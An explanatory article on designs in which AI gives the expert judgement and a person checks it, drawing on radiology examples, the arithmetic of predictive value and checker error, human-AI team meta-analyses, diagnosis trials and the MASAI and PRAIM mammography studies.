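# AI as expert, human as checker: how the design works, its use in medicine, and where it fails

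## What does it mean for AI to be the expert and a person the checker?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give answers that people used to get from trained specialists. They mark tumours on scans, draft documents and steer cars. In many organisations that use them, the AI supplies the expert judgement, and a person checks it and decides what to do about it. Radiology, the reading of medical images, is a clear example of this division of labour.

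Suppose a family doctor in England sends a man of 62 for a chest X-ray because he has had a cough for six weeks. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at the five hospital trusts in its trial, LungIMPACT. A radiographer takes the image. A program called qXR checks the image for 29 kinds of abnormality and returns it to the hospital's archive with marks and labels on it. Say it marks a nodule, a small round spot, in the right lung. Hours or days later, a radiologist opens the image with the marks in view. She checks whether the spot is a nodule, since two crossing blood vessels or the end of a rib can look much the same, and decides that it is.

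Then she checks whether the patient smokes and whether an X-ray from four years ago shows the same spot. An old, unchanged spot is probably a scar, and she can leave it alone. A new spot in a heavy smoker calls for a CT scan (a far more detailed, cross-sectional image) within days. She writes her conclusion in the report and signs it, and the other doctors act on it.

The radiologist did two jobs here. As verifier, or checker, she decided whether the AI's output was correct before anyone acted on it. As interpreter, she worked out what that output meant for this man. These jobs are separate, because the AI can be right about the nodule even when the best response is to do nothing. Different people can also do them. For example, a radiologist may confirm the nodule and leave it to the family doctor to decide whether a frail patient would want the scan.

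Other specialties divide the work in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management* describes software that outlines and measures the aorta, while the physician verifies the result, corrects errors and stays responsible for the decision. The AI in this design is an adviser. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes that term from the psychology of teams, where it means a party that gives expert help without authority over the person it helps. The main difficulty with the design is that the person who makes the final decision may have less expertise than the AI.

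### What a flag means for one patient

Interpretation can look like a formality once the checker has confirmed that the AI is accurate. Some arithmetic shows why it isn't.

Two numbers describe how well a test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test leaves alone. A doctor looking at a flagged image needs a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. It depends on the test and also on the prior risk, meaning the chance of disease before anyone saw the result:

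positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prior risk) ÷ (sensitivity × prior risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior risk))

Take an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and run it on two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | Prior risk 1% | Prior risk 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| of whom the AI flags | 90 | 2,700 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,900 | 7,000 |
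| of whom the AI flags | 495 | 350 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 90 of 585, about 15% | 2,700 of 3,050, about 89% |

The same flag from the same software is probably a false alarm in the low-risk column and probably right in the high-risk column. The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag from this AI multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 30 to 70 become 540 to 70. The AI contributes only the factor of 18. Somebody has to supply the starting odds, which come from the patient's age, symptoms and history.

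How much a missing flag rules out also depends on the patient's prior risk. At a prior risk of 1%, about one unflagged patient in 940 has the disease. At 30%, about one in 23 does. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports an example from an emergency department, where 99.7% of the patients whom the AI cleared of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) did not have one. The figure was that high largely because few of the patients had the condition. Only 4 of the 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the AI missed one of the four. The review warns against applying the 99.7% to patients at higher risk, such as those with major injuries.

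Low prior risk is common in practice. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the reported share of chest X-rays with any pathology between 1% and 20%, and the share for a single disease can be far smaller. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran detection software over the stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from hospitals and township clinics around Yichang, China. Tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of them, or 0.3%. The software flagged 13,515 patients, of whom 229 had confirmed tuberculosis. That is a positive predictive value of 1.7%, so any one flag was weak evidence. (The true value is probably somewhat higher, because some flagged patients may have had tuberculosis that no test picked up.) The radiologists who first read these X-rays had suspected tuberculosis in 679 patients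 and were right about 70, so the software found more than three times as many cases.

Knowing only that an image was flagged also leaves out how high it scored. The Yichang software gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.35. About 4% of patients who scored above 0.75 had confirmed tuberculosis, compared with about 0.2% of those between 0.35 and 0.44. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would have cut the number of flags by two thirds but missed 40 of the 229 cases. An accuracy figure isn't enough to choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a needless follow-up test.

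The worked example also treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they can vary somewhat. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that one product's performance varied between hospitals, possibly because of differences in patients and equipment, though the study could not establish the cause. An interpreter who relies on the manufacturer's figures may therefore be using the wrong ones for their hospital.

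### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

The radiologist in the opening case is a human in the loop, meaning that no AI output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With autonomous AI, the output takes effect without a person approving each case, and staff may see only the cases the system passes to them.

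*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sorts hospital software in much this way. Its example of a human in the loop is a clinician who reviews a warning about a deteriorating patient before treating the patient. Its example of a human on the loop is a conversational system that contacts patients by itself, with staff reviewing selected conversations afterwards. Its automated example is software that extracts data from patient charts and hands over the cases it cannot resolve. The paper also cites a programme in Utah that allows AI to refill prescriptions.

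*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, another systematic review, notes that the field has no standard terms. "On the loop" is especially broad, covering everyone from an operator with a hand near the stop button to a nurse who reads transcripts the next morning. The operator may prevent a harm that the nurse can only limit or keep from happening again.

The same X-ray software can also be used as a second reader, which makes the radiologist the expert and the AI the checker. She reads the unmarked image first and forms her own opinion, then sees the AI's marks and looks again if they disagree with her reading. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, by Wilson, Natali and colleagues, discusses this order as a human-first protocol, in contrast to AI-first protocols. The order matters because a radiologist who has already committed to a reading can compare it with the AI's answer,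 while one who starts from the marks has to form her own view with the AI's already in front of her.

An AI used as a sorter determines which cases people see first, or whether they see them at all. In LungIMPACT the AI's marks were available every day, but the software sent suspicious images for immediate reporting only on randomly chosen days. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly (44 days against 46). *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a milder form at a clinic in Singapore. Radiologists give same-day reports on X-rays that the AI labels abnormal, and family doctors may look at the "normal" ones without waiting for the radiologist. These doctors can also depart from this order by asking for an early report on a "normal" image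 that worries them, or by acting on an "abnormal" one before the radiologist has reported.

Radiologists in England and Singapore still report on every image, but Jiang and colleagues propose that radiologists in Yichang read only the 14.5% that the software flags. The software's answer would be final for the other 79,804 patients, so a sorter of this kind is autonomous AI for every case it sets aside. Those patients included 44 with confirmed tuberculosis, all of whom the radiologists had originally missed too. The number of cases found would depend on the people reading the flagged images. They would find 70 if they confirmed only what radiologists had spotted the first time, and 229 if they trusted every correct flag.

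### What a real check needs

A signature on a report is poor evidence that anybody checked it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a human to a decision does not in itself improve outcomes. The problem is older than AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces it back through decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, including Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

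Several recent works list what a human reviewer needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names usable evidence, time, authority and a way to change the outcome, and argues that without them approval becomes largely a formality. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the oversight of AI that writes and tests software, adds competence and vigilance. Gaube and colleagues include the organisation around the reviewer, including its staffing and how it divides responsibilities. The lists overlap considerably, and most of their items fall under four conditions: enough time, enough staff, knowledge or evidence independent of the AI, and authority to overrule it.

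*Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that the time available for a decision be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it is shorter, the action does not belong in an approval queue. A routine chest X-ray easily meets this requirement because it can usually wait hours or days, while a hazard in front of a moving car may leave a second or two for a decision.

Even with ample time for each case, staff can fall behind if cases arrive faster than they clear them. England performs more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to Woznitza and colleagues. Assuming a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take more than 350,000 hours. False flags add to the load. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection software can slow radiologists down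 because they have to check every detection to sort the true from the false. But reporters in the LungIMPACT trial said they dismissed most false marks quickly. The trial's results give some reason to be wary of that speed. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI had marked abnormal and the human reporter had called normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray both had called abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by reporters among such cases, and the comparison doesn't show that a longer look would have found the cancers.

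The checker needs evidence that does not come from the AI, and this is the condition easiest to overlook. A radiologist can read the image unaided, fetch an older one or order a CT scan. A heat map showing where the software located the abnormality may help her find it, but the map comes from the same model as the flag, so it is not separate evidence that the flag is right. Someone who cannot read X-rays can use the image, flag and heat map to confirm little more than that the output looks typical.

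But a checker can use independent evidence in place of skill. The Yichang radiologists, who had spotted 70 of the 273 cases by eye, could hardly have verified the software's other 159 correct flags by looking at the same images again. Laboratory tests on the patients' sputum could have verified them, and a nurse with no radiology training could have sent off the samples.

The checker must also be able to overrule the AI and have that decision take effect. The law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of the EDPS's advice includes the freedom to act without fear of repercussions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output. Even with that formal power, incentives can discourage checkers from using it. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.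 A radiologist who has to justify every disagreement in writing, but not her agreements, will probably disagree less often than she should.

Managers cannot easily tell from the records whether a reviewer is really checking the AI's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, and it proposes planting faults on purpose and counting how many the reviewer catches. Without such a test, a low number of corrections could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody looked hard, as Poursoltan and colleagues observe. A high number of disagreements is also hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from patient records, and the human had made the mistake in nearly half of the cases where the two differed.

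## When does a human check improve the AI's answer?

A checker corrects some of the AI's wrong answers and changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. The check improves the result only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The checker's catch rate, c, is the share of wrong AI answers that she corrects. Her wrongful override rate, f, is the share of right AI answers that she changes to wrong ones. After the check, the right answers are those that the AI got right and she left alone, a(1 − f), plus those that the AI got wrong and she corrected, (1 − a)c:

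team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a, the accuracy of the AI alone, only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × f.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 answers from each of two AIs, correcting half of their errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overriding one in twenty of their right answers (f = 0.05).

| | AI that is 80% accurate | AI that is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers | 200 | 20 |
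| of which she corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Right AI answers | 800 | 980 |
| of which she spoils | 40 | 49 |
| Right answers after the check | 860 | 941 |

The checker raises the weaker AI's accuracy from 80% to 86% and lowers the stronger one's from 98% to about 94%. Her skill is the same in both columns, but with the stronger AI there are only 20 errors to catch and 980 right answers she might wrongly override. Even if she caught all 20 errors, her wrong overrides would keep accuracy at about 95%. If she caught half of them, she could wrongly override no more than about 1% of the right answers without lowering accuracy.

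The condition is easier to use when written as odds. The check helps if c ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). This checker's ratio is 10 to 1, so she improves the answers of any AI that is less than about 91% accurate and worsens those of any AI above that. As the AI gets more accurate, she has to become more selective to avoid making its answers worse.

The rates c and f depend on the AI and the question as well as the checker, although the formula makes them look fixed. Someone who learns that the AI is nearly always right will probably override it less, which lowers f but may also lower c. Both rates also depend on how predictable the AI's mistakes are. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which maximising the accuracy of the AI alone could make the human and AI less effective together, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. Noticing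 an error counts as a catch only if the checker then supplies the right answer, which is automatic for a yes-or-no question but much harder when a patient could have any of fifty diseases.

### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every error the same, but a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to a follow-up scan and some worry. Suppose 10,000 patients are scanned and 1,000 have the disease. The AI is 98% accurate, with 100 missed cases and 100 false alarms. If the same checker reviews every answer, she catches 50 of the missed cases but dismisses 45 of the 900 correct flags, so the number of missed cases falls only from 100 to 95. She also removes 50 false alarms but adds 445 by flagging 5% of the 8,900 healthy patients the AI had correctly cleared, so the number of false alarms rises from 100 to 495.

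She could instead review only the patients the AI cleared and accept every flag, or review only those it flagged. In the last column of the table, a missed case counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2,100 |
| She reviews every answer | 95 | 495 | 590 | 2,395 |
| She reviews only cleared patients | 50 | 545 | 595 | 1,545 |
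| She reviews only flags | 145 | 50 | 195 | 2,950 |

Reviewing only the patients the AI flags gives the fewest errors but the most harm. Harm is lowest when the checker reviews only the patients the AI clears, although this gives the most errors. This approach beats the AI alone as long as a missed case is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. If she reviews every patient, a missed case has to be 79 times as bad before her review improves on the AI alone.

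The factor of 20 is a value judgement that would differ for another disease. If a flag led straight to major surgery, false alarms would matter far more, and reviewing the flags could be the best use of her time. Under the Yichang plan, radiologists would read only flagged X-rays, as in the last row.

### The checker's errors must differ from the AI's

A checker can rarely catch an error that she would have made herself. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each read 80% of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of images, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 96% of the time. If they misread the same images, choosing between them can't raise accuracy above 80%. In Yichang, for example, the radiologists also missed every confirmed tuberculosis patient the software missed.

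Independence is also easy to lose. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had some doctors write down their own diagnosis and then paste it into a chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis drew on the doctor's answers anyway. A doctor in that position may mistake a repetition of her own opinion for an independent one.

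Even if the errors do differ, the two answers still have to be combined into one, and a fixed rule can do this. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested software that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The study averaged the AI's probability with senior doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses. The AI alone was 97% accurate, the senior doctors 96.8% and the averaged answer 98.1%. The comparison used only 100 cases, so the gain over the AI is roughly one case.

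Doctors who make the choice themselves don't always benefit from the AI's help. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet on average the radiologists read no better with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. Its help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, but it made the radiologists worse when the AI's confidence was low.

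### Checking must be cheaper than doing the work

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds and doesn't require knowing how they were found. A mathematical proof may likewise take years to find, but a competent reader can check it line by line, and so can software if the proof is in a formal language.

A cited source makes an answer partly checkable in this way. If an AI recommends a dose and links to the guideline, a pharmacist can read the passage in a minute or two. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of the text-generating systems behind chatbots, cautions that a citation lets the reader check a claim but does not show that the source supports it. The cited passage also does not show what the answer left out. The review describes a test in which a model had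 the guideline on preventive antibiotics for surgery. In two of 20 simulated scenarios, the model still gave advice with significant prescribing risks, with faults that included gaps in coverage and a failure to repeat a dose. A pharmacist who looked up only what the answer mentioned could easily miss such an omission.

A checker can't verify an AI's reading of an X-ray by following a chain of steps, so she has to read the image herself. If the AI marks a nodule, she can start with the marked spot, but if it reports a normal image, she has to search all of it, which is the work the AI was meant to save her.

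If the checker redoes every answer she rejects, her average time per case is the time for one check plus the time for the full task multiplied by the share of answers she rejects. The checker in the first example rejects 14% of the answers from the 80%-accurate AI. If the task takes 10 minutes and a check takes 3, she averages 4.4 minutes per case instead of 10. If a check takes 9 minutes, she averages 10.4 and would be quicker without the AI. A hospital might still want the slow check because it raises accuracy, but the check wouldn't save staff time.

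Checking also needs to be quick because good checkers are scarce. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) observes that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but checking its output takes the same skills. An AI can write a 20-page report in seconds that takes a specialist hours to check. Bara has not yet tested the framework in practice.

There is some evidence that teams of people and AI do well on work that people can check against a text. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI appraised systematic reviews together. The teams were 89% to 96% accurate, better than either the people or the AI alone. This may be partly because an appraiser can go back to the relevant passage of the review.

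### Experiments that measured the human, the AI and both

To find out whether a check helps, an experiment has to measure the AI alone, the human alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled only experiments that did all three in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers work from January 2020 to June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

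They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (their typical spread), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
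| Against the better of the two, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with the AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result is directly relevant to human checking.

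Two tasks in the analysis show how the split arises. Both used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. In every 100 bird answers, the AI got 27 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them, a catch rate of at least 63%. In every 100 hotel review answers, people changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

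People who are weak at a task can still gain a lot from the AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This comparison shows a large benefit from AI assistance, but it doesn't show whether the students improved on the model's answers or made them worse.

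The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = +0.19), though with only 34 such comparisons this could be chance. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a similar gain for written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals gave high marks for medical validity to about 85% of the explanations that AI drafted and physicians revised, compared with 65% of those written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. A physician revising a draft can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones, whereas a checker with a yes-or-no question can only accept or reject the AI's answer.

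The results vary a great deal around the averages, and the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. The baseline also slightly overstates performance when working alone, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which chance is more likely to have inflated. This bias seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54, though.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and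 AI handled different parts of a task, which the 2024 analysis could hardly test because only three of its experiments had tried it. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the underlying numbers may contain errors.

### The GPT-4 diagnosis trial and its successors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial run in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The researchers gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told the other half to use only their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave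 points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The physicians' median score in the trial was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between the two physician groups was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a useful gain remains possible.

This result concerns a 2023 model and is weaker evidence about checking than it may appear. The physicians used a chatbot however they liked, without training, and were not given a finished AI answer to check. The researchers, however, had refined the prompt that produced the 92%. That figure also comes from three runs through the same six cases. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician, because people had already gathered and summarised the relevant facts for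 each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

Other randomised trials of AI help with open-ended diagnosis have been more encouraging, although Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, still counts this as the only one. Everett and colleagues reused the six cases and the scoring with 70 doctors and built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and set out where the two disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first and then consulted it. The 75% used for comparison came from the second group's first answers, so part of that group's gain may have come from a chance to think again. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, and neither group differed significantly from it. The new design brought the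 doctors close to the AI's level, but the results gave no sign that they improved its answers.

With a newer model, GPT-5, people using the AI still did much worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Participants without AI were right 37.2% of the time, those with it 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. Those in the AI group answered first and then saw its suggestion. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, they corrected themselves 85 times out of 178. Of their 69 right first answers, they changed only one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion.

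GPT-5 rarely misled these doctors, and they lost most of the possible gain by keeping their own wrong answers. If every wrong final answer given despite a correct suggestion counts as a wrongful override, their wrongful override rate was roughly 38% to 52%, compared with 5% in the worked example. At that rate, they would have done worse than the AI alone even if they had caught all of its errors.

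Combining a physician with AI may work better for treatment decisions than for diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case, which *Calibrated Reliance* notes could reflect either useful thought or the burden of checking. But in a 2026 study reported by the medical information service epocrates, a newer model alone scored a median of 89% on management cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. The study doesn't show how physicians would score with the newer model's help.

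The trials above all used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. No group of patients received the model's advice without a clinician, so the trial can't show whether the officers' checking made that advice better or worse.

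## How is the design used in medicine, and what has it achieved?

Hospitals and clinics usually need to know whether clinicians serve patients better with AI than without it. Large studies with real patients have tested this for radiologists who read images with AI's help, and for doctors and other clinicians who get AI advice during a consultation. AI also drafts notes and letters for clinicians to edit and sign, but there is much less evidence on how this affects patients.

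### Reading mammograms with AI

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have one, and two radiologists normally read each woman's images, because a second reader picks up some cancers that the first one misses. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

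1. Software called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first decided.
3. The radiologist, who knows the score, reads the images. If the score is 8 or higher, she then looks again with the AI's marks on the suspicious areas.
4. She either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. She can take a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

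In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The researchers let the radiologists see the score on purpose. They expected them to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. In effect, the AI gave the radiologist a prior risk before she looked at the images. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how well the score sorted those in the AI group:

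| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, she would find one cancer in about 100 hours of reading mammograms scored 1 to 7.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. It marked 490 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the mark was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Only longer follow-up could show whether any of the other 301 had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed. The radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, they made 114 of their 440 recalls because of symptoms the women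 had reported, such as a lump.

### What MASAI showed

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a good screening programme has few of them. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and excluded 19 from the analysis.

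| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (interim analysis) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The last row amounts to 44% less reading work. The researchers counted readings and did not time them.

Most trials test whether a new method is better than the old one, but MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is at most slightly worse. This makes sense when the new method saves something valuable, in this case radiologists' time. The researchers decided in advance that they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading.

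The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed, though narrowly. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. That is true of the women in the trial, but the result is weak evidence that other women would see the same benefit.

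At the upper limit of 1.18, AI-supported screening would lead to about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether 44% less reading is worth that risk is a value judgement, and a country with a severe shortage of radiologists might reasonably accept a larger risk.

The higher sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it does not mean that the AI prevented many interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That works out to about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared as interval cancers within two years.

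Finding these cancers early may still save lives. But some might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and treating a woman for such a cancer leaves her worse off. The expert panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial's planned outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer, which would be the most direct evidence.

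The trial shows that one radiologist with AI, plus a second for the riskiest cases, can do about as well as two without it. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), an American journal on managed care, says the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scored ones. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgement.

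All the reading in MASAI took place at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read a mammogram alone. A clinic with less experienced readers might get worse results.

### PRAIM: the AI waits for the radiologist

PRAIM, a German study, included more than four times as many women but did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the images. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either could choose to use the AI.

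The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their list of cases before opening the images. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the software worked as a second reader. An alert marking the suspicious area appeared only after the radiologist had read the mammogram and called it normal. She could then change her mind or reject the alert.

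The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a high yield given that screening finds cancer in about six in 1,000 women in this population. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would have missed these cancers without the alert. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the researchers plan to use longer follow-up to find out how often that was a mistake.

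The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. MASAI's interim analysis found a similar difference in detection, with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 compared with 5.1.

These PRAIM figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the two groups with different kinds of cases. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The corrected results held up in several further checks, but they are weaker evidence than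 a randomised trial would give. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

More than half of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Some of these early growths would never become dangerous, so overdiagnosis is a larger worry in PRAIM than the overall increase suggests.

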